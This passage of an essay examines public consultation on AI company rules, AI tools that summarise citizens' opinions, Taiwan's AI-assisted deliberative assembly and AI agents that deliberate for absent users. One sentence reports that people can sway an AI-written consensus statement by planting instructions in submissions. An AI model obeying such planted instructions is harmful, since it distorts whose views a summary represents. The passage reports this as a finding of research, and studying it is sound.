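- They merged similar statements and gave every principle equal weight, even though people probably cared more about some than others.
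- They reworded statements as instructions to the model, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
- They used the same training prompts for both constitutions, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

The score also removed the hardest questions. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the two opinion groups disagreed about them, so the constitution gives the model no guidance about this conflict.

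The public constitution shared roughly half of its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
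| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
| Resemblance to US political opinion | 2 to 3 points lower | 2 to 3 points higher |

The two models were about equally capable, and human raters found them about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues report a small, barely statistically significant advantage for Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness. The bias result is clearer, but Anthropic describes the difference as small.

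Although the model was trained on the public's principles, its answers were less like the public's. The researchers think it refused more often to give political opinions because its constitution called for impartiality. If so, a model can behave as people want without giving the answers they would give. But nobody directly measured how closely either model followed its constitution, so it is hard to say how much the public's principles changed the model's behaviour.

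### Whether the companies changed their rules

Anthropic did not replace its constitution with the publicly written one, but it reported in the March 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle from this research on respect for disability rights. Though small, the change is a clear case of public input reaching a commercial product.

OpenAI's next exercise dealt with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

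Participants were not asked to read the Model Spec, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that four in five people approve of it. The figure also depends on how the model interpreted the document, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. OpenAI chose the prompts, and a different selection could have produced more or less agreement.

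Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they meant. It also conceded that a process with so many automated parts might not provide enough legitimacy.

In January 2026 OpenAI released more of the data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes about 15,000 criteria, many written by participants, for judging answers to 986 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which often reflects the dominant views. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted the model to leave out religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. Hitzig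 and colleagues offer the data for studying such disagreements and diagnosing how models behave. They stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

Public input probably had a limited influence on OpenAI's rules in 2026. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", with many changes since 2024. But it groups these efforts with feedback forms and published criticism, so it is difficult to tell how much the public-input exercises contributed. Staff from across OpenAI approve the final text.

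There is less evidence that public input has influenced Anthropic. When it published its survey of 52,000 Americans in June 2026, it called public input "critical" and pointed to policy proposals related to the findings, but announced no resulting change to Claude's constitution.

### Who has the final say

One objection is that companies can use these exercises to look democratic while keeping all the power. This is often called participation washing, and OpenAI named it as a risk when it announced its grants. The objection applies to both companies, since neither gave the public a binding vote.

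Collective Constitutional AI says that its researchers did not take lightly the responsibility of "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy", and it avoids claiming that the participants spoke for the US public. Anthropic was less careful in a policy memo, which claimed that the method increases representation, accountability and transparency. The claim about transparency is fair, because the researchers published their data and explained their choices. But participants had no way to make Anthropic use their constitution, so the claim about accountability is not justified.

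OpenAI has given several reasons for keeping the final say. In 2023 it said the grants were early experiments that complemented government regulation and were not meant, "at least for now", to produce binding decisions. In 2025 it added that participants had judged individual answers without considering wider effects. An answer that seems harmless in one conversation might help someone run a targeted political persuasion campaign across millions. A rule might also require the model to infer a user's intentions more reliably than it can.

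These are good reasons not to adopt the preferences of 1,000 people automatically. But the same concerns apply to ordinary citizens' assemblies, which address them by letting members hear from experts before making recommendations. OpenAI could have explained its concerns to the participants and asked them to reconsider. Its reasons also don't justify making the company the judge, since it has a commercial interest in what its models are allowed to do.

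Governments usually keep the final say over citizens' assemblies too, so a lack of binding power doesn't make consultation worthless. However, voters can remove a government that ignores good advice. People who dislike an AI company's rules can stop using its products or ask for new laws, but they can't vote out its management.

It is less clear whether the companies have gained much legitimacy from these exercises. Participants in Collective Dialogues were fairly positive, and 79% believed their contributions would be used appropriately. But in Anthropic's survey of the general public, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution, compared with 43% for independent experts. Most respondents had probably never heard of the exercises, so the survey doesn't show whether consultation would increase trust among people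 who knew about it.

A binding vote would also leave the companies in control of the questions. OpenAI limited its grants to questions about model behaviour, partly because it could test different answers by changing its models. But people in the risk-ranking exercise cared most about oversight and regulation, and 27% of those in Anthropic's survey put slowing AI development for safety among their top three measures. Even full control over how a chatbot discusses vaccines would not give people a say on these issues.

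Companies could make consultation more credible without promising to adopt every result. They could agree in advance to publish every proposal that reaches a set level of support and to explain each rejection. OpenAI did part of this in 2025, when it explained why it had rejected some proposed changes. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that companies work with outside organisations under written terms or other independent safeguards, and cites the charter of Meta's Oversight Board as an example.

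## Field use of AI to summarise thousands of opinions

Most of the exercises for AI companies had participants vote on short statements, and votes are easy to count. Governments more often receive free text, such as letters, survey answers and meeting transcripts, and officials rarely have time to read it all. Talk to the City, the AI Objectives Institute's open-source tool, uses language models to turn such text into a report that people can browse.

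### From a comment to a report

Suppose a city asks residents about a new cycle lane, and a baker writes, "The lane has halved my deliveries, but my daughter can finally cycle to school." Yasukazu Nishio, a Japanese programmer who has lectured on the tool, describes a process that would handle her comment roughly as follows.

1. The organiser puts the comments in a spreadsheet with one column for the text and one for an ID number. The baker's is comment 412.
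2. A language model extracts the separate claims. From comment 412 it might take "The lane makes deliveries harder for shops" and "The lane helps children cycle to school".
3. Software groups claims with similar meanings. One of the baker's claims joins a cluster about local business, and the other joins a cluster about children.
4. A language model writes a title and a summary for each cluster.
5. The software publishes the clusters as a map on a web page, where readers can open a cluster and trace its claims back to the comments.

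*Talk to the City*, the institute's own description of the tool, mentions a report built from interviews with activists in Michigan, whose links lead to the source videos. Such links let readers catch invented or distorted claims. Anyone who opens comment 412 will see that "harder" is a weak paraphrase of "halved", and that the baker has mixed feelings about the lane, which the map hides by putting her two claims in different places.

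Links are much less help with omissions. If the model had extracted only the complaint about deliveries, nothing in the report would point to the missing half of the comment. To find such gaps, somebody has to draw a random sample of comments and look for each one in the report. Links also don't show whether another way of grouping the claims would give a different impression, or whether the people who commented resemble the people who didn't.

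The size of a cluster can also mislead if a report counts claims rather than people, because people who write at length are counted several times. Nishio (2024), in a lecture at Cybozu Labs, describes a test on public comments about AI and copyright sent to Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs. The tool extracted 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people, or about three each. Polis avoids this repeat counting because each participant has one vote per statement.

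Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute discussed the problem of paraphrase with Audrey Tang in a 2023 meeting, which Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published as *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*. Turan's team was working on a chatbot that would speak for a cluster of opinions, and he wanted it to carry a disclaimer, "Because people will say, I would never say this." Tang thought this might be an advantage, because wording that a speaker can barely live with may be the wording that reaches the other side. That is a reasonable defence of paraphrasing by a mediator, because participants can reject the mediator's text. It doesn't work for a summary sent to officials, who will take it as a record of what people said even though nobody has asked those people whether they accept the new wording.

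### Recursive Public, Tokyo and the wider record

Recursive Public, one of the projects OpenAI funded, used Talk to the City to help set an agenda. The project involved vTaiwan and the British policy institute Chatham House. People voted on statements about AI in Polis, and Talk to the City turned the data into a report on the most important topics in AI deployment, which readers could filter by level of consensus. At the 2023 meeting, Jia-Wei Cui of vTaiwan explained that the data came from the project's English-language international track, not its Taiwanese one. When another participant asked where a Chinese version of the report had come from, Cui wasn't sure and said there were too many versions. Links to the original comments are of limited use if readers can't tell whose comments they are. The project produced a list of topics for discussion, which OpenAI had not promised to act on.

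Takahiro Anno, an AI expert, ran for governor of Tokyo in June 2024. He said that candidates normally use an election to broadcast their views, but that he wanted to use his for "broad listening", or gathering and summarising the views of voters. Within ten days of entering the race, he had published two Talk to the City reports, one on reactions to his candidacy and one on issues before the Tokyo assembly. According to Nishio's notes in *The wackiness of political parties*, his campaign put a manifesto of about 100 pages on GitHub, a site where programmers propose and track changes to shared files, and updated it as voters responded. Public comments could change the manifesto quickly because Anno was free to rewrite it whenever he liked, but he lost the election, so the changes did not become public policy.

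The winner, Yuriko Koike, later took Anno on as an adviser, and her government used broad listening for its long-term plan for the 2050s. Nishio reports in *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening* that the city received 11,622 opinions, from which it extracted and clustered 12,102 points. The consultation was large, but these figures measure only how much text the software processed, not whether the opinions changed the plan.

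The same gap appears in the largest review of the field. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises 50 cases from 22 countries that the German foundation examined with the OECD. The review sorts them into nine uses of AI. The most common are analysing contributions, answering questions through chatbots, and translation. In Cambridge, in the United Kingdom, an AI tool cut the time spent analysing responses to a 2024 consultation by about half. In Finland, more than 18,000 people took part in a consultation that the innovation agency Sitra ran on Polis. These are real gains in speed and turnout, but neither figure shows whether the summaries were accurate or whether officials acted on them. The Finnish case is also weak evidence for language models, since Polis can group people by their votes without one.

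Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants to run consultations, warns in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that consultation without action becomes "performative listening" and makes people cynical. She wants AI summaries to be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, lead back to the evidence, be open to challenge by the people they represent, and connect clearly to a decision. Talk to the City's links help with faithfulness and with tracing summaries back to the evidence. No summarising tool can connect a summary to a decision, because that depends on what the government has agreed to do.

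### Taiwan's assembly on information integrity

Taiwan is a better test, because Tang says an AI-assisted assembly there led directly to new laws. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang then headed, held an online Deliberative Poll on how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information.

In its report on the *Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, received 1,760 valid replies, and chose a sample that matched the population in gender, age and region. On 23 March, 447 people met in 44 online groups. They had balanced briefing materials, discussed proposals prepared by the organisers, and put questions to a panel of experts. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 of them stayed throughout and completed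 surveys before and after.

The automated part of the process was modest. Stanford's online platform managed speaking turns and time limits, encouraged quiet members to speak, and produced live transcripts, which made it easier to run dozens of small discussions at once. Tang has described the AI as "basically a glorified chess clock". But elsewhere Tang said that a language model "wove together" ideas from 45 rooms into a package, and that more than 85% of participants were happy with it. The ministry's report mentions neither the package nor a vote on it. It gives survey results for separate proposals, several of which had about 85% support. In the better-documented account, AI helped manage the discussions, while participants looked for common ground by talking to each other.

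| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine platforms heavily if their misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Make platforms detect and label AI-generated posts | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| Make platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

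Support for most of the proposals started very high and fell a little. The steep drop on disclosing algorithms is the most interesting result, since it suggests that participants heard objections they had not considered. An account that reports only a figure of 85% omits this drop. Some of the agreement was also imprecise. After the discussion, 85.3% said that platforms should bear "primary responsibility" for information integrity and 86.2% said that the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both.

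Tang overstated how representative the participants were by calling them "statistically the same as the wider polity". About 88% had a college degree or more. To match the workforce, the organisers wanted about 54% of the sample to need a computer or the internet for work, but 93% of participants did. Inviting people at random did not solve the forum's old problem that some people are much more likely to turn up than others.

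It is doubtful that the assembly caused the legislation. More than two weeks before it met, Tang told legislators that the ministry would take over regulating large online advertising platforms, and urged them to amend the Electronic Signature Act to make impersonation harder (Taipei Times, 2024). Tang now presents that act, passed in May, as one of two ideas from the assembly that became law. The other is an anti-fraud law, which the Taipei Times reported the Cabinet had approved in May. It took effect on 31 July and requires large advertising platforms to take down fraudulent advertisements and tell the police who paid for them.

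Participants had backed labelling AI-generated content, and the new law requires advertisers to disclose their use of deepfakes. But fraud was not one of the assembly's four topics, and the ministry's report claims only that the assembly's results align with the bill. In its news release, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, the ministry promised to treat the results as "important references". The clearest direct outcome was a meeting on 17 April, where large technology companies discussed the public's concerns and responded positively to the idea of submitting their models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre.

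The assembly may still have helped the bill pass. Tang says it showed legislators of every party that the measures had broad support, and that the legislators then passed them in record time. However, participants supported the measures at least as strongly before they deliberated, so an ordinary poll might have been just as persuasive. Tang also reports that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. If so, the law seems to have worked very well, but it might have worked equally well without the assembly.

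### Minority views in large summaries

An official who relies on a summary of 1,000 comments needs to know whether it leaves out unpopular views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with 18 language models. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated how well a summary represented it, among other qualities. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score all the summaries. The scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

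For two questions, on US tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, including one from somebody who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. These scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the gap.

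The gaps are small but consistent. Some are fair, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions can't include minor topics such as kombucha, and probably shouldn't. Missing an unpopular objection to tariffs is worse, since one purpose of consulting people is to find out who objects and why. The scoring model is also imprecise. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, which is moderate, though much better than general-purpose models achieved. The summarising models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

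People can also sway an AI-written consensus statement by planting instructions or loaded wording in what they submit, as Gudiño-Rosero (2026) found in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

### Merging statements table by table

Tessler and colleagues' plan for 1,000 people avoids such large summaries. A mediator would merge the statements from 100 tables of ten people in stages, ten texts at a time. That is well below the point at which quality levelled off in the 2025 study.

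Minorities risk losing a little influence at every stage. If each merger simply followed the majority, six people could decide their table's statement, six tables their cluster's, and six of the ten clusters the final one. In the worst case, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people would get their way over the other 784. A view held by three people at every table, or 300 in all, could vanish in the first round. The Habermas Machine does better than simple majority rule because it takes account of everyone's predicted ranking and lets dissenters send in critiques. But people at one table can't critique what happens to their statement two levels up unless the organisers send it back to them. Asking all 1,000 people to rank and criticise the final text would be an obvious safeguard, and would take each of them only a few minutes.

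Tessler and colleagues also worry that a statement written to please a very large group will be short and bland. *Habermolt* offers some evidence for this, comparing ten ways of producing a consensus statement across ten deliberations. The method that best represented the participants' opinions scored about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on the result. A model told to be specific scored 3 to 4, but its statements were less representative. This trade-off appeared in the scores of both AI judges, though its size differed between them. It makes sense, because every named deadline or budget gives somebody a reason to object.

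### Parties, unions and movements

Oleart and Palomo Hernández think all this effort goes into the wrong problem. In their view, the problem is that citizens' assemblies depoliticise public questions. Organisers invite people as individuals, steer them towards agreement, and leave out the parties, unions and social movements through which people without much money or status have usually made gains. Adding AI brings in many more individuals but doesn't change this. It also gives technology companies and the consultancies that run assemblies a new product to sell.

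They draw on their observations of European Union citizens' panels. In 2023, organisers of a panel on virtual worlds gave members goggles so that they could meet as avatars. The goggles were an obstacle for people less used to technology, and the session took place almost entirely by ordinary video call. The panel's final recommendations were friendly to business. On another panel, organisers used an image generator to create portraits of people the policy should help. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel itself.

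A tool like Talk to the City can also treat a group as if it were one person. If a union sends in a submission on behalf of 50,000 members, it takes up one row in the spreadsheet, the same as a submission from one baker. The consultation's organisers could give the union's submission more weight, but how much is a political decision that no clustering method can make.

In reply, Tessler and colleagues point out that small assemblies disadvantage everyone who doesn't get a seat, and that digital tools can narrow the gap between the people who deliberate and the much larger public affected by the result. Advocates of the technology also argue that the tools don't have to bypass organised groups. The AI Objectives Institute worked with a partner organisation on its Michigan report, which drew on interviews with activists. Anno used the same software to campaign for office, and in Taiwan elected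 legislators still made the law.

These replies show that the technology is compatible with party politics and organised campaigning, but they don't answer the point about power. A union can strike and a party can bring down a government, whereas a minister can ignore even an excellent summary with few consequences. Oleart and Palomo Hernández are less convincing when they treat assemblies and organised politics as rivals, since a movement could use a good summary of public opinion to argue for its demands. Their objection is strongest where a government or company holds a consultation to avoid negotiating.

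### AI representatives

*Habermolt* lets AI agents deliberate for people who are absent, whereas AI summaries and mediators still need people to write something. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written memory. It then joins debates it judges itself able to handle, writes an opinion in the user's name, and ranks the proposed group statements. It can also propose its own. The user can correct any of this at any time, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented her.

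By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The sample of interview-based opinions was small, at 33, but the most likely explanation is that the model fell back on its default patterns when it lacked information about the user.

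Users were supposed to correct such errors, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked, since the appeal of an agent is that it saves them the trouble. Correcting an agent's memory also leaves its earlier contributions unchanged, so the more an agent has contributed, the more its user has to fix.

The bigger loss is that the user doesn't deliberate. She never hears the argument that might have changed her mind, and nobody has to answer hers. She may read the winning statement later and reconsider, but the platform can't yet measure whether that happens. Participants in the Japanese poll turned against pension privatisation after discussing it, which agents working from their initial beliefs would have had no reason to do.
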